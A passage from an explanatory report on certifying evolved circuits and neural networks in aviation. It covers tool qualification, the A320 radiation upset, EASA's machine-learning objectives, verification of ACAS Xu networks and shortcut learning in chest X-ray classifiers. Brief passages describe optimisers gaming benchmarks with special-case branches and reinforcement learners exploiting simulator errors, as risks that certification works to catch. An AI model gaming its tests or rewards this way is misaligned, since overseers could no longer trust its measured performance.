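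The tests come from the requirements, so any code they don't run points to a missing test, a missing requirement or unneeded code. This could expose some of the tricks that optimisers have found. If an optimiser added a branch that ran only for its benchmark's inputs, requirements-based tests would probably never enter it, and someone would have to explain why it was there.

Coverage would not expose a 16-bit kernel that fails on large values, because a single test with small numbers can run every line. DO-178C deals with that risk separately, through tests with abnormal inputs and a review of the code's arithmetic. In a typical neural network, almost every calculation runs for every input, so full coverage is easy to reach and means very little. This is one reason regulators are working on separate rules for neural networks.

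### When a tool needs qualification

An evolutionary algorithm is a *design tool*, because it can introduce an error into the product. An equivalence checker is a *verification tool*, which can fail to detect an error but cannot introduce one. Under DO-254, a company does not have to qualify either kind of tool if someone independently assesses the tool's output. The FAA expects this assessment to cover all the errors that the tool could introduce or miss.

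Without such an assessment, the company must take further steps for design tools at levels A to C and for verification tools at levels A and B. It may cite a tool's record on earlier projects if it shows that the record is relevant to the new use, but for a design tool, a good record is never enough by itself. For example, a company could not rely on the ST5 antenna alone to qualify the program that designed it for work on a flight-control chip.

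DO-330 describes how to qualify a tool and defines five levels of rigour. The strictest applies to tools whose output becomes part of level A software. At that level, the developer has to treat the tool much like flight software, with its own requirements, tests and records.

EASA (2026) restated the principle for AI-based tools in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

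The rule suits a case such as AlphaEvolve's rewrite of an arithmetic circuit. An equivalence check against the old circuit would fully verify the new one, so the company would not need to qualify the optimiser. At level A or B, it would then have to qualify the equivalence checker or confirm the checker's result in some other way.

The rule helps less against hidden dependencies, because qualification mainly guards against tools that malfunction. Thompson's evolutionary algorithm worked as he intended, scoring circuits on how well they told two tones apart and keeping the best. Even if a company qualified the same program to the strictest level, the program could still produce a circuit that worked only between 26 and 36 °C. Independent verification can also miss hidden dependencies, because engineers check the output against the requirements, which by definition don't include them.

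### The tone discriminator as a test case

Suppose a company wanted to use Thompson's 1996 circuit in an aircraft to decode a two-tone data signal, as part of a level A function. The basic requirement is an output of 0 volts for 1 kHz and 5 volts for 10 kHz. At level A, the company would also have to specify what happens during silence and at other frequencies. The circuit's output flickers between about 1.6 and 4.5 kHz, so this step alone would raise a question about behaviour that the fitness function did not test.

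The company would next have to classify the chip as simple or complex. The FAA accepts a device as simple only if tests and analysis can show that it works correctly under all foreseeable conditions. It considers the number of functions and whether a clock controls the circuit. The tone discriminator relies on just 32 cells, but it would count as complex because it has unclocked feedback loops and a timing mechanism that nobody has identified.

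At level A, the project would stop at the design review. The company could submit the logic diagram that Thompson and Layzell drew, but the reviewers would find nothing in it that measures the length of a pulse. They would also find cells that have no wired path to the output and cannot be traced to any requirement. Most companies' design standards would forbid the unclocked loops anyway.

The review is less demanding at level C, where a company has to show only that the design meets the company's own standards, so one with permissive standards might pass. It would still have to verify the circuit's timing, which the FAA asks for at all three levels and for both simple and complex chips. Neither static timing analysis nor simulation works on this circuit, and a chip manufacturer cannot supply figures for an effect that nobody has identified. At level D, where a failure would have only minor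 consequences, the FAA does not require companies to follow its hardware guidance, so the environmental tests might be the main obstacle.

DO-160 describes tests for temperature, altitude, humidity, vibration, power supply, radio interference, lightning and other stresses. The company chooses the severity based on where the equipment will sit on the aircraft. Even in one category for temperature-controlled, pressurised areas, equipment must work from −15 to 55 °C. The tone discriminator would fail this requirement because it made errors when its case was at 23.5 °C and at 43.0 °C.

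The same tests would expose some of the other dependencies found in evolved circuits, but not all of them.

| What the circuit depends on | What happens during environmental testing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow range of temperatures | Engineers heat and cool the equipment | Exposed |
| Radio signals from nearby PCs | A shielded chamber blocks the signals | Exposed |
| An undisturbed power supply | Engineers apply voltage spikes and interruptions | Probably exposed |
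| An oscilloscope connected to the output | Monitoring equipment may provide the same path to 0 volts | Could pass |
| The order in which a computer loads the design | The equipment loads it in the same order every time | Passes |
| One particular chip | Engineers may use the same unit throughout | Could pass |
| Two conditions not occurring together | Engineers mostly apply one stress at a time | Could pass |

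A design's dependence on one chip could go undetected because environmental tests usually use only one or a few units. The manufacturer also tests the units it sells, which would catch an obvious failure, such as that of the evolved oscillators that produced no output on two new chips. But a unit could pass a short production test at room temperature and still tolerate less heat than the one used in the environmental tests.

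A circuit can pass separate tests for heat and low supply voltage but fail when the two occur together. Suppose it fails if a signal arrives more than 10 nanoseconds late, and heat and low voltage each delay the signal by 6. The circuit passes both tests, but the combined delay of 12 nanoseconds makes it fail. Engineers can check such combinations in digital designs by analysing timing at the corners, where operating conditions such as temperature and voltage are at their extremes together, but they cannot do this for a circuit whose timing mechanism is unknown.

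Conventional designs can also fail under an unexpected combination of conditions. *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, Belgium's space-weather centre, describes Qantas Flight 72, on which an Airbus A330 pitched down violently in 2008, injuring more than 100 passengers. Australian investigators blamed a limitation in the flight-control software combined with a fault in one of the three units that supplied it with air data. The faulty unit produced two false spikes about 1.2 seconds apart, and the software responded as if the aircraft were about to stall.

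Regulators would therefore refuse the tone discriminator mainly because nobody can explain or analyse it, and the environmental tests would be a second barrier. A modern AI-written chip in ordinary Verilog would get much further through the approval process, because engineers can analyse its timing and trace its code to requirements. It might still work only for certain inputs, as the 31 faulty ChipArc designs did. Independent review of the requirements and tests should catch some of these errors, but none of the FAA's objectives for custom chips requires the company to list what stayed constant while an optimiser chose the design.

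### Overarching Properties and innocuity

DO-254 and DO-178C assume a particular way of developing a product, which makes them hard to apply to new technology. The *Overarching Properties* are a proposal to judge a product by three general properties instead. They grew out of FAA-sponsored workshops, and the FAA presented them publicly in September 2016. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) defines them, but it is not official guidance.

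Daw and Holloway define three terms in *From Skepticism to Understanding*. *Intent* means that the written description of the product's behaviour is correct and complete, judged against what its users, the regulations and the safety assessment require. *Correctness* means that the product matches this description under foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the product that the described behaviour does not require has "no unacceptable impact". They define an unacceptable impact as one that compromises the safety assessment.

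Innocuity is the most unusual of the three when applied to an evolved circuit, because evolution leaves in many parts that the task does not require. A manufacturer could permanently fix the 68 cells of the tone discriminator that Thompson could clamp, which would be good evidence that they can do no harm. Leaving them active would be riskier, since Thompson tested their effect only under laboratory conditions.

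Layzell's accidental radios would also have failed to meet this property, even if a steady signal from a nearby PC had let them pass as oscillators. An oscillator doesn't need an aerial, so the company would have to account for the metal tracks that served as one. It could not call the tracks harmless while they let the PC control the output.

The FAA already applies a similar idea to circuit blocks that a company buys from a supplier. The company must make sure any functions it doesn't use are disabled and cannot interfere with the ones it uses.

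But innocuity concerns superfluous parts, and many hidden dependencies involve parts that the product needs. The tone discriminator can't do its task without its unidentified timer, so the timer's sensitivity to heat is a problem of correctness. Daw and Holloway's definition of foreseeable operating conditions leaves a gap here, because it covers only "all known normal and abnormal conditions". If nobody knows that a condition matters, a manufacturer could argue for correctness in good faith and still be wrong.

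The proposal also leaves a great deal to judgement. The working group spent much of 2017 and 2018 writing criteria for deciding whether a product has the three properties, but case studies showed flaws in that approach, so the group published the properties alone. A manufacturer has to argue that its product has them, and an assessor has to decide whether the argument is convincing.

Researchers have since tried the properties on real systems. Daw and Holloway describe one case in which a neural network monitored the health of an aircraft battery. The analysts established innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness because they doubted the data were representative. The FAA's research centre applied the properties to a level A system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026).

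### The Airbus A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark in smooth air and clear weather when its nose suddenly dropped. The drop lasted 4 to 5 seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, BEA. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

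The flight recorder showed that the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up and down, had moved, so turbulence was not the cause. The autopilot was flying. The suspected cause was the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), two boxes made by the French company Thales. According to New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026), engineers who examined the boxes found no physical damage.

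Airbus concluded that radiation had probably corrupted data in one of the computers. A fast-moving particle can strike a chip and flip a stored bit, which engineers call a *single event upset*. The error disappears when the computer next overwrites the bit, so there may be no trace of it to find. SIDC reports that Airbus engineers ran many scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out every explanation except a single event upset.

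On 28 November, Airbus told airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that one version of the computer, ELAC B, was vulnerable when it ran software version L104. Earlier software on the same hardware and the newer ELAC E were not affected. In the worst case, the elevator could move sharply enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, and EASA and the FAA made this compulsory the same day.

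About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, roughly half of all A320-family aircraft in service. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 US-registered aircraft might need the change, with three hours of work for each. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide were still waiting by 1 December.

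Airbus (2025) attributed the risk to "intense solar radiation", but the Sun may not have caused this event. SIDC notes that no burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. A powerful solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level, but not until 11 November.

The NTSB's preliminary report describes the software design only as a possible contributing factor. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* dates that report to 29 January 2026. In July, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) kept the ban on L104 and allowed other suitable computers as replacements, but still called the malfunction a possible contributing factor. The NTSB had not published its final report by August 2026.

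The event tests whether the approval process reliably catches a design that depends on a condition, in this case that no particle corrupts certain data. It can't show how often optimisers produce hidden dependencies, because people designed this system and there is no evidence that an optimiser was involved.

Radiation was a known condition, and *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) lists guidance on it from both EASA and the FAA. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, also explains the usual defences. Airliners often have memory that corrects its own errors, but this does not protect data inside the processor. The main defence is to have several computers do the same calculation and compare the results. Software can help by keeping three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, EASA required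 such a defence in the software even though the system already had redundant computers.

Daniels suspects, though he says this is a guess, that L104 added a function that the other computer did not cross-check, and that the software did not protect its critical data well enough. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that Airbus had designed the update to protect against loss of control. EASA confirms in a notice about the July directive that the update introduced the susceptibility.

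Ordinary testing would have had little chance of finding this sensitivity to atmospheric radiation. DO-160 contains no test for it, and the FAA states that its hardware guidance does not cover single event effects, so the evidence has to come from a separate analysis. Long bench tests don't help much either, because neutrons, which cause most of these effects, are roughly 300 times as common at cruising altitude as at sea level. A month of continuous testing on the ground gives about as much exposure as two and a half hours of cruising.

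The authorities responded quickly once Airbus had traced the problem. They issued a worldwide order 29 days after the incident, and most of the fleet was flying again within a few more days. This was possible because every affected computer ran the same software under a known part number, and airlines could return to an earlier version without the fault. If each circuit had instead adapted to its own chip, there would be no common version to withdraw, and engineers might have to investigate every unit separately.

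## Approval of neural networks in aircraft

A trained neural network in an aircraft is software with a part number, so airlines could withdraw a faulty one as quickly as they withdrew the A320 software. Approving a network is harder, because engineers following DO-178C are expected to trace code to requirements. A network's behaviour comes from its *weights*, thousands or millions of numbers set automatically during training, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

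The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. It first published a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later presentation to the FAA, summarises the gap: a machine develops the low-level design, which people cannot directly understand or trace directly to functional needs. Thompson's tone discriminator would fail a design review for much the same reason.

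### The draft standard

The committee is writing a standard to fill this gap, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. The model must be fully trained before installation and must not change in service. In aircraft, the standard applies only up to level C. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that there is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B.

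The standard's central idea is *learning assurance*, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns. Engineers first write requirements for the model and the software that prepares its inputs and outputs. They then collect and check the data, train the model and verify it. After that, DO-178C and DO-254 apply as usual to the software and hardware that run it. Before handing over, engineers must make sure the model will perform as well on the real system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, they can check this only on the whole integrated system.

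The draft treats sensors, graphics processors and other supporting equipment as "random hardware", so engineers presumably handle their failures as chance events with a known rate. That works for a memory chip that wears out, but not for a model that has adapted to the distortion of one type of lens, because nothing has failed when someone fits a different lens. Engineers would have to catch that dependency through the rules on data and testing.

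SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments, but it had not appeared by early December. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027.

### EASA's proposals

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. The proposal is a general framework, and a second proposal is meant to add it to the rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) gave 2026 as the expected date for the second proposal, but EASA did not include it in a list of recent work that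 it gave to a conference in September.

Companies work from EASA's concept papers. These are not law, but EASA already applies them to certification projects through *special conditions*, requirements written for features that the existing rules do not cover. Issue 02, from March 2024, contains the detailed objectives. In it, EASA says it will not accept machine-learning parts at level A or B at first, and it rules out models that continue to learn in service.

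EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, and systems that operate with no human present. It also adds *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. Reinforcement learning is the closest of these methods to artificial evolution, because the reward serves the same purpose as the fitness function. If the trials take place in a simulator, the model can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as Feldt's braking programs did.

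### What the objectives in Issue 02 require

A company must declare an *operational design domain* (ODD), the range of inputs and conditions for which it wants the model approved. For a camera system, this could include altitude, weather, brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Car makers usually describe driving scenarios, whereas *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) starts from the kinds of data the model could receive. EASA wants experts to review whether the list of parameters is complete and their ranges are right. The company must reassess the ODD after testing. It must also write requirements for monitoring these conditions in service and for detecting inputs unlike the training data.

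The data for a neural network must be complete, covering the whole operational design domain (ODD), and representative, with conditions occurring in the right proportions. A single landing in fog helps with completeness, but if a tenth of real landings take place in fog, a representative data set needs many more. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the examples in each, though it concedes that nobody can codify every background in an image. It also warns of errors when all the data come from one source, or when the camera used in development differs from the one in service.

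**Generalisation.** The company must put a number on how much worse the model could perform on new data than it did in development. One formula that EASA gives is

*G* < √[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*].

Here *G* is the gap between the error rates in training and in operation, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. *d* measures how flexible the type of model is, and is usually large for neural networks. With a *d* of 10,000, a million examples and a *δ* of 5%, the limit on *G* is 0.23. A model that made errors on 1% of its training data could therefore make errors on 24% of new data and still be within the limit, so the limit is useless for safety.

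EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose for large models, and suggests using a large separate test set instead. Using Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 independent test examples narrow the margin to about 1.2 percentage points at the same confidence. But both calculations assume that the data in service follow the same distribution as the data in development. If every example came from *c*₀, the conditions present during optimisation, even a very tight limit does not cover performance under other conditions.

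**Robustness.** Engineers must check that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the model's output anywhere in the ODD. They must also test it in adverse conditions, on inputs from outside the ODD and on *adversarial* inputs, which are designed to cause errors.

Companies usually train a model on powerful machines and then convert it to run on the aircraft's smaller computer. EASA requires them to check every conversion, assess differences between the two computers, including their mathematical software, and repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model. The final tests take place on the aircraft's computer with the real sensors connected. Graphics processors remain a gap because their parts can interfere with one another in complicated ways, and EASA says they need separate guidance.

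### The FAA's position

The FAA has no equivalent set of objectives and works project by project. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, explain that the company chose a level D function so that a mistake would do little harm. Collins described the operational design domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how such evidence could show compliance.

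The FAA also worries that ED-324 concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. The agency wants requirements for the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input and the completeness of its data. Requirements for the model itself should help with hidden dependencies, since a careful process can still produce a model that has them.

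The FAA's definition of behaviour is less helpful because it counts a model's outputs inside the operational design domain (ODD) as intended and those outside as unintended. An image can be within every listed range and still cause the model to make an error because of a feature that nobody listed. That error would count as intended behaviour, and it would raise the measured error rate only if the test data included such images.

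*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US national transport library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. The work behind the report, however, ended in September 2024.

### A proof about a collision-avoidance network

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They look up the advice in a large precalculated table that lists the best action for each situation. The table for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, is too large to store on board. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) describes how researchers split it up and compressed it into 45 neural networks. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and scores each of five possible actions. The system chooses the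 action with the lowest score.

These networks are much easier to audit than networks that take images as input, because they receive only five numbers and so cannot learn to rely on runway paint or the colour of the sky.

They are also small enough for *formal verification*, an attempt to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in some region. The property might be that the network never advises "no action" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Each network has 300 neurons, and each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Once the verifier has fixed which neurons output zero, the rest is linear arithmetic. There are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations, but the verifier can skip most of them by showing that many neurons never switch within the region.

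*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists ten properties for these networks. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, for a total of 186 proofs. In the original work, some proofs took days and others never finished, while the competition allowed 116 seconds for each. A successful proof is far stronger than any number of tests, but it covers only the stated property, not whether ten properties are enough or whether the five numbers from the sensors are correct.

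### How rounding can undermine the proof

Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but real computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In a common number format the answer is 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more digit than the format can hold, so the 1 is lost. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order in which a processor adds the terms, and that order may differ between the training computer and the one in the aircraft.

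Suppose a verifier proves that the score of a dangerous action is always higher than the score of a safe one by at least *m*. If rounding can change each score by up to *e*, the difference can shrink by 2*e*, so the proof holds on the real computer only if

*m* > 2*e*.

A proof that shows only that the dangerous action scores higher, not by how much, gives no such margin. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that the problem is real by finding inputs that broke a verifier's claims about a trained network. Because they searched for these inputs deliberately, their result doesn't show how often an aircraft would encounter one.

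*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes testing the ACAS Xu networks on every input they can receive. An extra first layer rounds each input to the nearest point on a grid, which makes the number of possible inputs finite and small enough to test. Engineers then run the network on all of them, using the same type of computer as the aircraft, so the check covers any rounding errors the computer makes. With 50 values for each of the five inputs, this takes 312.5 million runs, which is feasible. The method is impractical for images, because the number of possible greyscale images of only 100 by 100 pixels has more than 24,000 digits.

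The original table makes another safeguard possible. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Safety Net" that combines the networks with small lookup tables to reproduce the full table without loss. Like equivalence checking for chips, this depends on a trusted reference. Most networks have no such reference, because companies tend to use machine learning where nobody can write down the right answer for every input.

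### How researchers specified the ODD

Werner and colleagues also drew up a table of operating conditions for PYCASX, a research system based on ACAS X. It covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots and climbs or descents of up to 5,000 feet a minute. The conditions exclude bad weather and require both aircraft to broadcast their positions, so a pilot can know in advance that a glider without a transmitter is outside the approved conditions. Werner and colleagues leave experts to make the final judgement on whether such a list is complete. They note that with deep networks, developers often can't tell which features of the data most influence the model.

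Even with a complete list, covering it is difficult. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, worked with a simpler system that advises only climbs and descents. They divided its five inputs into ranges:

| Input | Number of ranges |
|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 32 |
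| Other aircraft's rate of climb or descent | 32 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 |

This gives about 55.3 million combinations. They cut the number to 192,000 by dropping the previous advice and assuming the other aircraft flies level. They then removed situations that could not end in a collision. For example, if the aircraft will be closest in 10 seconds and can close the vertical gap at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, an altitude difference above about 630 feet is safe. That left 76,416 combinations. The group's existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, covered 2,001 of these (2.62%).

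Stefani and colleagues designed the method to list untested situations, and it does this well. They point out that a combination counts as covered after a single example, whether or not the system gave the right advice.

Because the study assumes level flight, a company could test all 76,416 combinations and report 100% coverage without simulating another aircraft that climbs or descends. The two dropped inputs had 32 and 9 ranges, so each of the 192,000 combinations stands for 288 in the original count. If the network gave bad advice only when the other aircraft was climbing, or only after one piece of earlier advice, full coverage would not reveal it. Stefani and colleagues state both simplifications and present the study as a demonstration. In a real application, a reviewer would need to check what the company held constant before counting the combinations.

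### What the objectives would catch

EASA's objectives clearly improve on the rules for conventional hardware and software because they require a company to describe the conditions under which a model learned. How well the objectives work depends mostly on whether someone has listed the relevant condition.

| What the model depends on | What EASA asks for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One part of a listed range, such as daylight | Test data that cover the whole ODD | Exposed |
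| Two listed conditions not occurring together | Performance results for all pairs of ODD parameters | Probably exposed |
| Three listed conditions not occurring together | Coverage to the "necessary level" | Could pass |
| The arithmetic of the training computer | A comparison of the computers and repeated tests | Probably exposed, except on rare inputs |
| One model of camera | Checks for differences between sensors, and tests with the real ones | Probably exposed |
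| A feature of the data that nobody listed | Expert review, and detection of unfamiliar inputs | Could pass |

The requirement to cover pairs improves on environmental testing, which mostly applies one stress at a time. It is also practical, because ten parameters with ten ranges each produce only 4,500 pairs of ranges, compared with 10 billion full combinations.

The last row is the hardest to address. Monitoring the operational design domain in service does not help, because the monitor checks only the listed parameters. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is more promising, since the detector compares each input with the training data and can flag a change that nobody listed. But it may miss a small change that strongly affects the model's output. Separate test data does not help if it contains the same *shortcut* as the training data, which is a cue that predicts the right answer but is not what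 the model should detect.

When a company moves an approved model to another airport, EASA tells it to review the ranges in the ODD and says that it expects no new parameters. That expectation would be wrong if the model had learned to rely on a building beside the first airport's runway. However, EASA also requires the company to collect data for the new conditions and evaluate the model again. If the new test data include landings at the second airport, the model should perform worse on them, even if nobody has thought of the building.

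## Medical image classifiers that recognised the hospital

Medical image classifiers have had the same kind of flaw as the hypothetical landing system that relies on a building beside the runway. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gave the first detailed account of it in chest X-rays.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

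Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

They scored each network by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

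The classifier also scored much lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, than on the two combined. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Most Mount Sinai patients were inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, and the labels there also included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any X-ray, scores 0.861 on the combined test but is no better than guessing within one hospital.

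Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the two hospitals apart, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or image compression may have left traces throughout the image.

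Training on data from both hospitals did not evidently harm the network's performance in Indiana, where networks trained on data from one hospital scored only 0.725 and 0.756, but it greatly inflated the internal test score.

### How different disease rates create a shortcut

To isolate the effect of disease rates, Zech and colleagues built groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same number of pneumonia cases overall. In one group, almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai:

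| | Mount Sinai | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 990 | 10 |
| No pneumonia | 9,010 | 9,990 |

A network can reduce its training errors by learning the signs of pneumonia in the lungs, or by raising the score of any image that looks like it came from Mount Sinai. The second method raises the scores of 99.0% of the patients with pneumonia and only 47.4% of the others. For a cue that is either present or absent, the AUC is

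(1 + share of sick patients with the cue − share of healthy patients with the cue) / 2,

which here gives (1 + 0.990 − 0.474) / 2 = 0.758. A held-out test set from the same two hospitals rewards this shortcut just as the training data did. At a third hospital, looking like a Mount Sinai image no longer separates sick patients from healthy ones.

The next table compares the score available from the hospital alone, calculated with this formula, with the scores that Zech and colleagues measured.

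| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC at the same two hospitals | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better cue, the internal score rose and the gap between the internal and external scores grew. The Indiana scores are uncertain because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the gaps in the last two rows are too large to be plausibly due to chance.

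### COVID-19 detectors and their training data

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of infected patients, so they often took positive and negative examples from different collections. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

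With data like these, any consistent difference between the collections predicts the diagnosis perfectly. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls this worst-case confounding in its account of the work. In a table like the one above for Mount Sinai and NIH, two of the four cells would be zero.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Valencia data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks also did much worse on outside data. The negative images came from one hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

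The researchers also considered other explanations, but simpler networks had the same problem, and so did networks tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

### Ways of finding a shortcut

**Testing at another hospital** can reveal a shortcut without anyone having to guess what it is. But a lower score does not identify the cause, since patients and labelling methods also differ between hospitals. A good score does not prove that the model has no shortcuts, because the same shortcuts may work at the other hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest tube as treatment. A network that detects the tube could do well at many hospitals and still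 miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. DeGrave and colleagues likewise found that differences in patient positioning carried over between their two datasets. They concluded that less than half of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

**Saliency maps** highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. In the COVID-19 study, they sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. They are less useful when a cue is spread across the whole image, as the hospital's traces were in the pneumonia study. A map that highlights the lungs cannot show whether the network responded to disease or to the sharpness of the image there.

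Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether saliency maps reveal individual mistakes. They trained two networks on NIH images and examined 303,768 decisions by each, covering images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For a set of Stanford findings that radiologists had outlined, the better network's map peaked inside the outline 57.5% of the time, while radiologists asked to mark the same findings succeeded 88.8% of the time. They then combined the network's confidence with a measure of how strongly the map focused on the chest. This improved error detection by at most 0.011 AUC and made it worse for one network in Hanoi. Examining maps across many images can still turn up suspicious cues, but someone has to confirm them in another way.

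Altering the image confirms whether a classifier relies on a particular feature, on the same principle as clamping part of a circuit. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This cut the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 about 280-fold for the positive image and raised them about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

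The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed markers and image borders as well as the lungs. These edits show how the collections differ, but not necessarily which differences a classifier uses, so the researchers tested the classifiers on the edited images. The classifiers usually changed their answers.

*RoentMod* describes a newer tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray. Radiologists judged its images realistic 93% of the time. Tests with the tool showed that current chest X-ray models use signs of one disease as a shortcut to detecting another. However, editing only tests the changes that someone thinks to make, and it can leave traces in the image.

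**Testing the dataset** can catch a shortcut before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect only one cue, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive cases from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found both cues in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts.

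### When equally good models behave differently

In the pneumonia data, the shortcut raised the internal score, so training favoured it. Sometimes networks that rely on a shortcut score the same as networks that don't, and chance determines which kind the developer gets. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. These models can behave very differently in use.

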